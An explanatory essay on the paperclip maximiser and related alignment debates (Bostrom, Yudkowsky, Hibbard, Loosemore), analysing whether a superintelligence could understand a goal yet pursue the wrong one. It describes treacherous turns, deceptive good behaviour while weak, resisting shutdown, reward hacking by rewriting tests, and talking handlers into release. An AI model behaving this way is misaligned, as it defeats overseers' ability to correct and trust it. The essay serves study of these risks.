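# The Paperclip Maximiser: Can a Superintelligent Optimiser Be Both Unstoppable and Literal-Minded?

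## The paperclip scenario and the charge that it is inconsistent

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined superintelligent AI whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. In the usual telling, it turns the Earth into paperclips or factories for making them, and humanity dies as a side effect because the machine consumes what people need to live. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of AI, brought the example into circulation in the early 2000s. Both wanted to show that a machine could surpass humans in every ability and still pursue a goal that people would find worthless. The example has since become the standard illustration of the alignment problem, the problem of building an AI with the goals its makers intended.

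Many people find the paperclip story incoherent. They reason that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would surely know that nobody wanted the planet turned into paperclips. According to this consistency objection, the scenario needs an AI that is too capable for anyone to stop and too obtuse to grasp what people meant. The strength of the objection depends on the version of the story, and the best-known version differs somewhat from the ones Bostrom and Yudkowsky told.

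### Bostrom's two texts

Bostrom mentions paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a six-page paper he describes as a cartoonish sketch. The first mention is in a list of ways artificial minds might differ from human ones. He writes that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal and feel no wish to free itself. It could just as well have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. He pairs the two as examples of motives one would not expect in a person.

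Bostrom mentions paperclips again when he discusses what might go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He does not say what the mistake was, and nobody in the paper asks the system to make paperclips. However, he ends the passage with a warning to be careful what we wish for, which may have nudged later readers towards stories about wishes.

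Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. His later book defines it similarly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess.

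So Bostrom's machine is a good judge of people. It could kill its opponents or persuade them, and it might talk its handlers into letting it out of an isolated computer with only a text interface. People who cannot state their wishes precisely could ask a superintelligence to help them determine "the real intention of our request", and in so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, it would be better at ethics than they are. The 2003 paper that contains the paperclip maximiser thus describes a superintelligence as good at knowing what people mean, and the maximiser lacks only a motive to act on that knowledge.

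Bostrom argues that seeing the mistake would not give the machine this motive. His argument depends on the difference between a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues only as a means. Someone who saves up to visit a sister wants the visit for its own sake and the money only to make the visit possible. An agent that considers rewriting its final goal has to judge that option by the goals it has at the time. If it wants X, and coming to want Y would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change. Bostrom offers this as reassurance that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but the same reasoning implies that a paperclip maximiser would keep pursuing paperclips. The argument applies to a machine with a definite, explicit goal structure and one identifiable top goal. Bostrom exempts human beings, whose competing drives may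 not include a top goal, and the argument could also fail to apply to a machine built differently.

Bostrom returned to the example in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI managing production in a factory has the final goal of maximising the manufacture of paperclips. Asking for a fixed number instead would not limit the effort the AI puts into making sure of them. *AI and the paperclip problem*, an article on the economics website VoxEU, summarises Bostrom's reason for doubting that this change would help: the AI might still try to eliminate people as a threat, because they could use up the paperclips.

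### What Yudkowsky says he meant

In a podcast conversation with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said that, as far as he knew, he was the first to say "paperclips", on a mailing list where the idea probably began, though it could have been Bostrom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). Someone on the list had asked, in effect, what right people have to constrain things smarter than themselves, since whatever such things create will surely be worthwhile. Yudkowsky replied that he feared an AI with a "randomly rolled utility function". A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher scores. He worried that the highest score might happen to fall on a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip.

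On this account the paperclip stands for something worthless even to a very broad-minded observer who is ready to believe that a superior mind might value things beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky said the story was then "distorted" into one in which somebody builds a paperclip factory and the AI in charge of it takes over the universe. He told Harris that this version gets two things wrong. The first general AI, he said, will come out of a laboratory devoted to building one, and will not wake up by accident in a factory. He also said that the people in that laboratory will not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips, make money or end all war. He called those film plots, in which somebody has to be stupid so that there can be a conflict. He worried instead that it is technically hard to get an AI to have a particular set of goals, keep them and carry them out in the world, so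 that the AI does something random instead.

His complaint applies to Bostrom's own book, where the factory appears, and not only to careless retellings. People still tell the story this way, and not only laypeople. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, introduces the thought experiment as one about "poorly specified" AI and asks readers to imagine giving a capable system the single objective of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible.

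LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded, has renamed the machine. A historical note in its *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* explains that many people took the lesson to be outer alignment failure, in which people give the AI the wrong goal. According to the note, Yudkowsky meant inner alignment failure, in which people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from outside. The history is probably less tidy. The terms "inner" and "outer" alignment came into use years after the mailing-list exchange, and a randomly rolled utility function could come from a coding mistake as easily as from a training process that went wrong. Still, in both the note and Yudkowsky's 2018 account, nobody asked for paperclips.

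### The two theses behind the story

Bostrom later named the claims on which the scenario rests. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where one can move along one axis without moving along the other. On this view, a machine of almost any ability, including a superintelligence, could have making paperclips as its final goal.

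Yudkowsky defends a stronger form in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry he edited with others. It adds that an intelligent agent with a strange goal can exist without any difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. The entry gives the example of an alien that offers humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. In the version he gave Harris, they would research better methods, defend themselves against anyone who threatened production, and remember to harvest food so that they could keep making paperclips. He claims that an AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as effective as the civilisation that made them for pay, and would need no defect in its ability to reflect or peculiar exception in its code.

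The alien example shows that making paperclips well doesn't require an unusual mind. But the people in it make paperclips as a means to wealth, and would stop if the wealth were no longer worth it. The example does not prove the thesis's further claim, that the same competence can serve paperclips as a final goal. Yudkowsky himself has a reservation about the word "orthogonal". He told Harris that human beings are not like this, since making a person smarter might well change their values. He considers a paperclip maximiser a different kind of agent. The thesis is then that such agents are possible, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

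The instrumental convergence thesis, as Bostrom's 2012 paper states it, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these are useful for nearly everything. Yudkowsky gave Harris an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a sufficiently intelligent machine whose only goal is to bring coffee already has a reason not to let anyone switch it off, because it can't bring the coffee if it's dead. LessWrong's example of gaining resources is an AI that wants to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and converts all the matter within reach into computers to do it. Orthogonality allows a superintelligence to have the paperclip goal, and instrumental convergence explains why that goal would endanger people even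 though it has nothing to do with them.

### Three stories under one name

"The paperclip maximiser" therefore covers at least three stories, and the consistency objection does not bear equally on all of them.

In the literal-order story, an owner tells the machine to make as many paperclips as it can, and it does exactly that. This machine is literal-minded, meaning that it follows the letter of an instruction against its evident purpose, whether or not it understands that purpose. A household robot that is told to "get everything off the floor" and starts removing the floorboards would be literal-minded in this sense.

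In the wrong-goal story, the makers wanted something else, but the machine ended up with the goal of making paperclips. They may have written the goal wrongly, as the programmers do in Bostrom's 2003 example. Or the machine may have learned the wrong goal in training, when developers adjust a system until its behaviour scores well, because a system can score well for reasons its developers never intended. The smile-seeking AI that Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard disagreed about is a similar case.

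In the no-limit story, the owner did want paperclips and succeeded in giving the machine that goal. The trouble comes from what the goal leaves out. In an example from LessWrong, an optimiser with the nobler goal of eliminating cancer could achieve it by vaporising every human.

The objection is strongest against the literal-order story, where the disaster depends on how the machine interprets its order. The machine interprets it in a way that any competent listener would reject, even though understanding what people mean is one of the skills it supposedly used to outwit everybody. A defender can still say that the machine understood the order and followed it literally anyway. But then someone has to explain why the machine's goal is to follow its orders literally, and the defender has moved to the wrong-goal story.

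If the owner conveyed the goal by asking for it, the no-limit story becomes the literal-order story, because any sensible listener would know that a manufacturer who wants more paperclips does not want his children killed to make them. If the goal is instead built into the machine's design as its final goal, there is no request for it to misinterpret.

The objection, as usually put, barely applies to the wrong-goal story, because a machine with the wrong goal could still describe accurately, and even movingly, what its makers had hoped for. Critics can ask why it would not then revise its goal, or how it learned so much about people and still ended up with a goal so far from theirs. Those are serious questions, but neither depends on the machine misunderstanding anyone.

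People often raise a different doubt alongside this one, about the competence of the builders. Harris reported the physicist David Deutsch's view that people would have to be so stupid to build such a thing that they are very unlikely to do it. That view could be right even if the machine in the story were consistent.

### The objection step by step

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, named this puzzle the Singularity Paradox. (The singularity is the supposed moment when machines begin to design ever smarter machines, causing runaway progress.) In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy (2012) writes that "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense." His example is an order to "make all people happy". Any human, he writes, understands at once that this means health, wealth, talent, loving relationships and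 so on. A machine could instead kill everyone, since with no people left, all of them are trivially happy. It could also lobotomise them, fix smiles on their faces by surgery, or put them on a daily cocktail of drugs.

All of these belong to the literal-order story. Yampolskiy concludes that such a machine clearly lacks common sense, but his own description only partly supports this. He says the superintelligence considers only which method is fastest or cheapest. A machine that chooses this way may know perfectly well which method people would want and give that knowledge no weight. Most of his paper surveys proposals for keeping superintelligent machines from doing harm, including bans and sealed hardware, which would be worth discussing whether the machine failed to understand people or failed to care.

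Set out in steps, the consistency objection consists of three statements:

1. Nobody can stop the machine.
2. A machine that nobody can stop must have a good grasp of people, language and context.
3. The machine acts as if it lacked that grasp.

The first two statements imply that the machine has a grasp of people, while the third suggests that it does not. None of them contains the word "intelligent", which is an advantage because arguing over that word settles nothing. As Yudkowsky remarked to Harris, one can define "intelligent" to exclude any AI that is not nice, and the AI will go on building whatever it was building. The statements do not strictly contradict each other unless the critic adds that whatever acts as if it lacked a grasp of people really does lack it.

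Defenders have four ways out.

One response is to deny statement 2. A machine might overpower humanity without knowing much about people, for example through weapons or speed. A possible case described on LessWrong is that society has already handed so much control to AI that a system of modest general ability takes the rest with "some relatively narrow-domain trick".

Another is to reinterpret statement 3, so that the machine understands what people want but is indifferent to it. This relies on the machine having two separate parts, a world model and an evaluator. The world model predicts what is the case and what would follow from an action, including what people think and want. The evaluator scores the predicted outcomes, and the machine chooses its action based on those scores. A chess program has simple versions of both, since one part works out the positions that a move could lead to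 and another scores them. If a programmer reversed the scores, the program would look ahead just as well but play to lose. In a paperclip maximiser, the world model would predict its makers' horror, but the evaluator would count paperclips. Programmers know a minor version of this problem as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a system whose job is to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests.

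One could also drop statement 1 and accept that the machine is literal-minded but beatable. Harris mentioned the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who says he would unplug or shoot an AI that started making too many paperclips. Such a machine could still do harm, though the harm would be more like an industrial accident than the end of the world. Anyone defending the larger danger has to explain how the machine becomes unbeatable. One explanation is Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues its real goal once nobody can stop it. For example, a paperclip maximiser might run its factory obediently until it has copies of itself elsewhere.

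The last reply is that the critic is in no position to call anything the machine does obtuse. Harris compared people trying to imagine a far greater intelligence to chimpanzees trying to imagine one several times greater than their own. The chimpanzees would not think of the things that humans actually do. Similarly, according to this reply, conduct that looks senseless to people may make sense in a way they cannot see.

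## The smiling-face machine: can an AI understand a goal and still pursue the wrong one?

Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky had the first long public argument about whether a machine could know what people want and give that knowledge no weight. In 2001 Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building superintelligent machines that love human happiness. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard answered that this scenario required a machine clever enough to run the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face, which is the same consistency objection raised against the paperclip maximiser.

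### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) preferred to shape what a machine finds rewarding rather than bind it with laws. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined robots bound by laws, the first of which forbids them to injure people. Hibbard thought that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". His framework was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward.

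Under the proposal, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into much more intelligent ones as innate values, so that human happiness rewards them and unhappiness penalises them. The more intelligent machines could also learn to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and use those predictions as rewards.

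Hibbard was more careful than the later argument suggests. He never proposed relying on smiles alone. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because killing unhappy people would raise the average. His model was a mother's love, which values each child. His machine would also understand people. He expected its essential feature to be the ability to keep up close relationships and simultaneous conversations with billions of them.

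### The tiny faces

Hibbard's reply predates the published chapter it answers because he was responding to a draft. Yudkowsky circulated the draft in June 2006, and the finished chapter appeared in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The chapter uses Hibbard's column as an example of technical failure, which happens when code runs exactly as written but does not do what its author thinks it does.

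Yudkowsky described a hypothetical in which someone trains a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers) to separate smiling human faces from frowning ones. If the network put a tiny picture of a smiley in the same class as a smiling person, a superintelligence hard-wired to that network could get far more reward by covering the galaxy with molecule-sized smileys than by doing anything for people. Nobody would notice the problem during development, when the machine could not yet make such things. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who sides with Hibbard, quotes the passage at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014).

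In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email of 5 June, Hibbard (2006) complained that he had never proposed that kind of network. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, machines will read human expressions better than people do and "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. He then put the charge most sharply in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), a web page for readers of the chapter, where he wrote that Yudkowsky assumes the AI is both intelligent enough to control the galaxy and too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley from a human face.

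Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning must lead to a failure of intelligence or to a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky said he meant a failure of friendliness.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

In his email of 12 June, *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a face. Any program could do this by checking whether the two pictures' strings of ones and zeros match. Sorting pictures into "smile" and "not a smile" is a different task, because it needs a rule that the pictures don't contain.

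In his example, the training data consists of three smiles labelled positive and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars labelled negative. The AI then becomes a superintelligence and encounters new smiles, along with galaxies, nanofactories and smileys. One rule counts only the human smiles as positive, while another also counts the smileys. Both rules fit every label the AI received, and it can't work out which one the trainers had in mind by studying the new pictures more closely.

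*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates how many rules there are. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule answers yes or no for each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. One labelled image eliminates the half of the rules that misclassify it. A million labelled images halve the number a million times and still leave an unimaginable number. The choice among them depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules (such as simple ones) over others that fit the data equally well.

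Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather. Yudkowsky says he never found an original source and the story may not be true. It still illustrates his point, because a far larger network trained on the same photographs would have failed in the same way. If the army had wanted a weather detector, it could have used the same photographs and labels, and a network that learned to find tanks would have been the wrong result.

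Hibbard's reply of 15 June is the best thing he wrote in the exchange. He argued that people agree about what counts as a human being, and that they very clearly agree a molecular smiley isn't one. He said a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans".

This makes the counting argument much weaker. A superintelligence would not have to guess the trainers' rule from fifteen labelled pictures, since it could watch people, read what they write, or ask. But Hibbard's sentence contains an "if", because intelligence lets the machine find out what the consensus is and something else has to make the machine follow it. Hibbard designs the reward to do this. He does not show that it follows from the machine's intelligence, and the consistency objection works only if it does.

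Hibbard had already redesigned the reward. In a 2004 paper he proposed two interacting sets of learning processes. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and earns its reward when the humans it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to behave, with happiness as its reward. Yudkowsky saw the same problem one level up, since the machine could make molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of molecular smileys. Hibbard could answer that a speaker is obviously not a person, and Yudkowsky could ask again what makes the machine score things by that standard. Neither had a way to end this regress, which would require showing that training can get at least one of these targets right in a form that survives a large increase in the machine's power.

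*Magical Categories* describes a second way the machine could fail, even if its concept of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. While the machine is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. Hibbard's retort does not apply here, because the machine makes no mistake about what a smile is. He could fairly object that he had asked for happiness, and that a face wired into a grin isn't happy, but that is an objection to the choice of goal rather than to the machine's intelligence.

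### No spirit inside the code

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) tried to explain why Hibbard's answer seems so natural. He wrote that even competent programmers slip into imagining an AI as a ghost in the machine. They picture a ghost that already has sensible aims, reads its code as a set of instructions, and reinterprets them if the programmer has made a mistake.

A human employee does repair a badly worded order from her manager, because she wants things that the order doesn't mention, such as keeping her job and being useful. A program has no such wants unless its code or its training put them there. As Yudkowsky wrote in an email of 6 June 2006, "The AI *is* the code." Some people have the opposite fear, that an AI will tear out whatever constraints its makers give it. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky asks where that decision would come from. Expecting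 an AI to rebel and expecting it to kindly correct its orders are the same error, because both assume wants that neither its code nor its training put there.

A program could still check its plans against what its makers meant, and Yudkowsky thought it an extremely good idea to build in such a check. But he pointed out in 2011 that somebody has to write the check, and can write it badly. A machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might score highest by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, since a machine that has to ask first should ask before it alters anyone's brain. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky calls software that does what its users mean a "major, nontrivial technical challenge". So his claim is that builders have to supply both the ability and the motive to read people charitably, not that machines must be literal-minded.

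### How knowing and scoring come apart

In the simplest design, a world model predicts outcomes and an evaluator scores them using a fixed list of features. Improving the world model makes the machine's predictions more accurate and helps it find more plans that would work, but it doesn't change the list. Suppose the improved model correctly predicts that a plan would horrify people. This prediction can change the machine's decision only if those people might interfere and alter the outcome, or if the evaluator scores horror itself as bad.

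Better understanding can even make the result worse. A weak planner with a flawed evaluator may never find the plans where the flaw matters. A strong planner considers more plans, and the flawed evaluator selects the strangest of them.

Experience can correct the machine's world model without correcting its evaluator. If the world model predicts that a bridge will hold and the bridge falls, the machine can learn from the error. If the evaluator scores smileys too highly, the machine makes them, they turn out as predicted, and it gets the high score. Only people's protests would indicate a problem, and these change the evaluator only while people can still train it. Yudkowsky's June emails describe how that correction can come too late. A young AI can't make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it for making them. By the time it can, its makers' frowns lower the score far less than so many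 smiling faces raise it.

Hibbard had already accepted the distinction this reply relies on. His *Reply to AIRisk* describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means. On that description, the two halves of his contradiction concern different parts of the machine, since controlling the galaxy belongs to its means and counting smileys as happiness to its motives. His 2001 design separates the two especially sharply, because simple machines learn the values first and engineers then hard-wire those values into a much cleverer machine.

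### An illustration with two plans

In a simple example with invented scores, a machine can choose between two plans. Its evaluator gives Plan A, helping people, a score of 100 and Plan B, making tiny faces, a score of 1,000,000. The machine's world model is perfect, so it knows both scores and knows that people would approve of Plan A and hate Plan B.

If nobody can interfere, the machine chooses B. Its knowledge that people disapprove makes no difference, because approval does not enter the score.

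Now suppose people stop plan B with probability p, and a stopped plan scores 0. The expected score of B is then (1 − p) × 1,000,000. This is more than 100 for every p below 0.9999, so B has the higher expected score in all those cases.

| Chance that people stop plan B | Expected score of B | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | B |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | B |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | B |
| 0.9999 | 100 | tie |
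| 0.99999 | 10 | A |

Disapproval now affects the machine's choice, but only because people who disapprove might interfere. A very weak machine that understands people chooses A because it can foresee that they would switch it off if it chose B. A strong machine with the same evaluator and the same understanding chooses B. Good conduct from a weak machine is therefore poor evidence about its evaluator. The evidence is even poorer if the machine understands people well, because an equally weak machine that understood them less might try B and get caught.

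The numbers also create a problem for defenders of the scenario. A threshold of 0.9999 means the machine gambles on B even when it has only one chance in 5,000 of succeeding. A machine with just these two options would start misbehaving long before it was likely to succeed, so its makers would get plenty of warning. The example needs a third option, doing A now and B later, to explain why the machine would behave well until it is strong. If the machine expects p to fall to 0.1 eventually, waiting is worth about 900,000 points.

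A reader of *Magical Categories* argued in the comments that the smiles a young AI could earn by pleasing its programmers are trivial compared with what it could make later, so its main reason to behave well would be to trick them. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn. Besides a bad evaluator, it requires a machine that takes future scores into account and expects people to leave its evaluator alone in the meantime.

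The machine's choice also depends on B's score. If B scored 200, the machine would choose it only when p was below 0.5. The extreme threshold arises because the evaluator adds points for every extra face, without limit.

On paper, the evaluator is also easy to repair by having it subtract more than 999,900 points whenever people disapprove of a completed plan, so that A wins at every value of p. In June 2006, Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about the remaining task, which is to make "people disapprove" in the evaluator refer to what actual people think, and not to some sign of approval that a powerful machine could manufacture. Yudkowsky (2015) named his essay *The Value Loading Problem* after this difficulty.

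### Possible, but how likely?

The reply rebuts the charge of contradiction. A critic who argues that a machine that understands people would not make tiny faces has to assume that the machine also scores outcomes by what it understands people to want. A builder might well design it that way, but intelligence alone does not guarantee it.

It does not follow that anyone will build the smiling-face machine, and Yudkowsky's evidence that someone might was weak. He stressed that Hibbard had published the proposal in a peer-reviewed journal, which shows that an intelligent person could propose something of the kind. But by June 2006 Hibbard had repudiated the hard-wiring. He wrote that he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper, and that there was no chance of that happening. Yudkowsky also attacked a cruder version of the proposal, which left out the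 voices, the body language and the warning about single numbers.

The counting argument proves that labelled examples never determine a unique rule, but not that a learner is likely to pick a bad one. If the lack of a unique rule were enough to make bad rules likely, machine learning would hardly ever work, because almost all the rules that fit a set of photographs are useless on the next photograph. Yet Hibbard pointed out in 2006 that face-recognition systems were already doing a good job of identifying people in surveillance video. Learners evidently have biases that suit many ordinary problems. Yudkowsky, however, worries about cases where a machine has powers and options that did not exist when its trainers chose the examples. His argument gives a good reason not to treat past success as a guarantee in those cases, but it provides no estimate of how often things would go wrong.

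### When one network learns both

An engineer could locate the world model and the evaluator in the machine from the two-plan example, but not in many modern systems. Developers typically train one large neural network to predict text, then adjust it until people rate its answers highly. The network's information about the world and whatever steers its behaviour are spread over the same set of numbers.

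Some people have long suspected that intelligence and values belong together. Another commenter on *Magical Categories* wondered whether the brain has separate regions for them, since he seemed to arrive at his moral views in much the same way as his scientific beliefs. Loosemore describes a type of AI whose motivation runs on the same distributed mechanism as its thinking, so a large amount of context influences every aim.

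A shared network does seem to make one kind of failure much less likely, the crude confusion of smileys with people. In Hibbard's 2001 design, simpler machines train the evaluator, which is then frozen. In a single network, the concept of happiness that helps to predict what people will say is also available for deciding what to do, and it is far richer than a smile detector's.

But a network can have a concept without acting on it. A novelist can keep a murderer's aims in mind for years without adopting them, even though the same brain holds her own aims. A network that has a good concept of what people want will probably also have a good concept of what people will rate highly. During training the two nearly always lead to the same answer, so the ratings cannot show which one the network is acting on. This is Yudkowsky's problem of the smiles and the smileys again, except that the network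 now understands both concepts well. The split between world model and evaluator remains as a question about behaviour, namely which concept the network would follow if the two led to different choices.

*Complexity of value*, an entry on LessWrong, gives a reason to expect that an AI could understand a goal and still pursue the wrong one. A system that learns to get correct answers on many different problems should acquire a general core of truth-finding that carries over to problems unlike any in its training. Humans, for example, worked out general relativity although no hunter-gatherer needed it. The entry claims that doing the right thing has no such simple core. A system trained to behave well on problems A, B and C may therefore misbehave on a very different problem D, even if it understands D completely. Its abilities would then generalise further than its values, whether or not the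 two share a network.

Hibbard's point about consensus is the natural answer. What people value is itself a fact about the world, and a good truth-finder can learn it. The network would only need to aim at whatever the people concerned would want on reflection, and its general understanding could fill in the rest, including for problem D, without a full catalogue of human values. That aim is fairly simple to state, but so is "get high ratings", which fits the training data at least as closely because training rewards high ratings. Reasoning about intelligence in general can't settle which of the two aims a network ends up with, and researchers have begun to test this on language models.

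## The happiness machine: would an AI notice that its goal is a mistake?

A critic can accept that a machine might know what people want but score outcomes by something else, as the smiling-face machine does, and still argue that a superintelligence would notice its goal was a mistake and correct it. It would study its own design as well as the world, and its makers would be telling it that something had gone wrong. Loosemore based his case against the doomsday scenarios on this argument. His main target was the scenario in which a machine's makers want it to make people happy, but it drugs or rewires them instead.

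### Drips, jars and the Golem Genie

The happiness machine comes in several versions. In a 2012 *New Yorker* article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure. It might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, wrote that a superintelligence might find it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to maintain a world that suits them as they are. Loosemore quotes both passages and calls the machine the Maverick Nanny.

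In 2012, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm described the general type, which they called a "Golem Genie" after the clay servant of Jewish folklore. It has two properties, superpower and literalness. Superpower means that the genie can reshape reality as nothing before it could, so it reaches its goals by efficient methods that nobody expected. For example, it might maximise pleasure by filling the universe with trillions of digital minds that each run one pleasant experience in a loop. Literalness means that the genie "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values", so it acts against common sense.

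"Recognizes" is ambiguous here. The genie may be unable to understand a vague or implied wish, or it may understand the wish and give it no weight. The consistency objection applies to the first kind of genie, while the second is the smiling-face machine again. Muehlhauser's passage about the jars is similarly imprecise, because it describes a machine that its makers have successfully given "motivations of benevolence towards humanity". Loosemore is entitled to object to that wording, since a benevolent machine would care whether people wanted to live in jars. The scenario requires a machine whose goal merely looked benevolent when somebody wrote it down.

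### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Perverse instantiation*, defines it as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) repeats two of Bostrom's examples. An AI whose goal is to make us smile paralyses our faces into permanent smiles, and one whose goal is to make us happy implants electrodes in our brains' pleasure centres.

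Programmers could fail to see this coming because, as John Danaher explains in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, people have filters, some innate and some learned, that hide most of the ways of reaching a goal. Someone who wants to make people smile thinks of jokes, but an AI without those filters would also consider acting directly on their facial muscles. It would not need malice to do so. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, remarks that fictional genies look for ways to trick the person making the wish, whereas this sort of agent does exactly what its goal requires and violates the person's unstated wishes as a side effect.

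Stating the goal better may not solve the problem. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* suggests that the electrodes would not satisfy a richer standard of well-being such as PERMA, a psychological model covering relationships, meaning and accomplishment as well as pleasant feeling. But it also adapts Yampolskiy's example to this richer goal, and in that version the machine meets the goal of making all people flourish by killing everyone.

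Bostrom anticipated the objection that such a clever AI would know what we meant. In the guide's summary, he answers that it would know, but its goal is to make us smile, not to do what we meant when we programmed that goal. He adds that the AI would care about its makers' meaning only instrumentally. For instance, it might find out what they meant in order to prepare a treacherous turn. This is still the standard answer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise says that an AI which recognises what its designers want might still follow the objectives they gave it.

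### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore regards this answer as the contradiction itself and not a way out of it. He does not claim that machines would share human morals or have to think like people. He only holds them to ordinary standards of logical consistency, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI capable enough to be unstoppable knows that its own reasoning can go wrong.
2. When it announces the dopamine drip and its makers protest, the protest is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong in this case.
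3. To carry on regardless, it must treat its conclusions as beyond correction. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
4. An AI cannot coherently accept both this doctrine and the plain fact of its own fallibility.
5. An intelligent AI would spot the conflict in its design and modify itself to remove it, which would also make it safe.

He supports the first step with a list of things such an AI would know about itself. Many of its abstract concepts have no clear boundary in the world. New information can overturn its current beliefs, and its probability estimates contain errors. The techniques behind its reasoning engine may be under review, and an update could change its conclusions. It also has limited time and memory, so it must cut its searches short, and where it stops can affect the answer.

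He then imagines the programmers raising all this with the Maverick Nanny. They remind it that its reasoning can fail and that a design error that sets it against their intentions is a perfect example of such a failure. They tell it that this is why they are challenging its use of the dopamine drip. He writes that the scenario makes sense only if the machine replies, "I don't care."

The first step is hard to dispute, and the second is reasonable if "gone wrong" means the machine's behaviour has departed from what its makers intended. The argument depends mainly on the third step, that only a belief in its own infallibility could explain the machine's indifference.

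### Logical machines and swarms

Loosemore suspects that people overlook the contradiction because they have one kind of AI in mind, which he calls the Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as symbols for things in the world, combines them into statements, gives each statement a degree of truth, and derives new statements by fixed rules. Its goals are also statements, and it chooses the actions it expects to satisfy them best. A single goal statement, such as "maximise human happiness", can therefore steer everything the machine does, and nothing else in the design would counteract a mistake in it.

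His alternative is "swarm relaxation". A swarm system consists of many small elements, most of which need not represent anything. Weak constraints between the elements favour some ways of fitting together over others. All the elements adjust at once until the system settles into a state that satisfies as many constraints as possible. Reading bad handwriting works something like this. The same scrawl, halfway between an H and an A, looks like an H between T and E and like an A between C and T, because the surrounding letters affect how we interpret it.

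In a swarm system, motives would settle the same way. The idea of making people happy would be linked to choice, company, health and freedom from physical restraint, and a plan for compulsory drips would conflict with nearly all of them. Loosemore counts zero logical minds that already work at a human level and about seven billion swarm minds that do, since he classes human beings as swarms.

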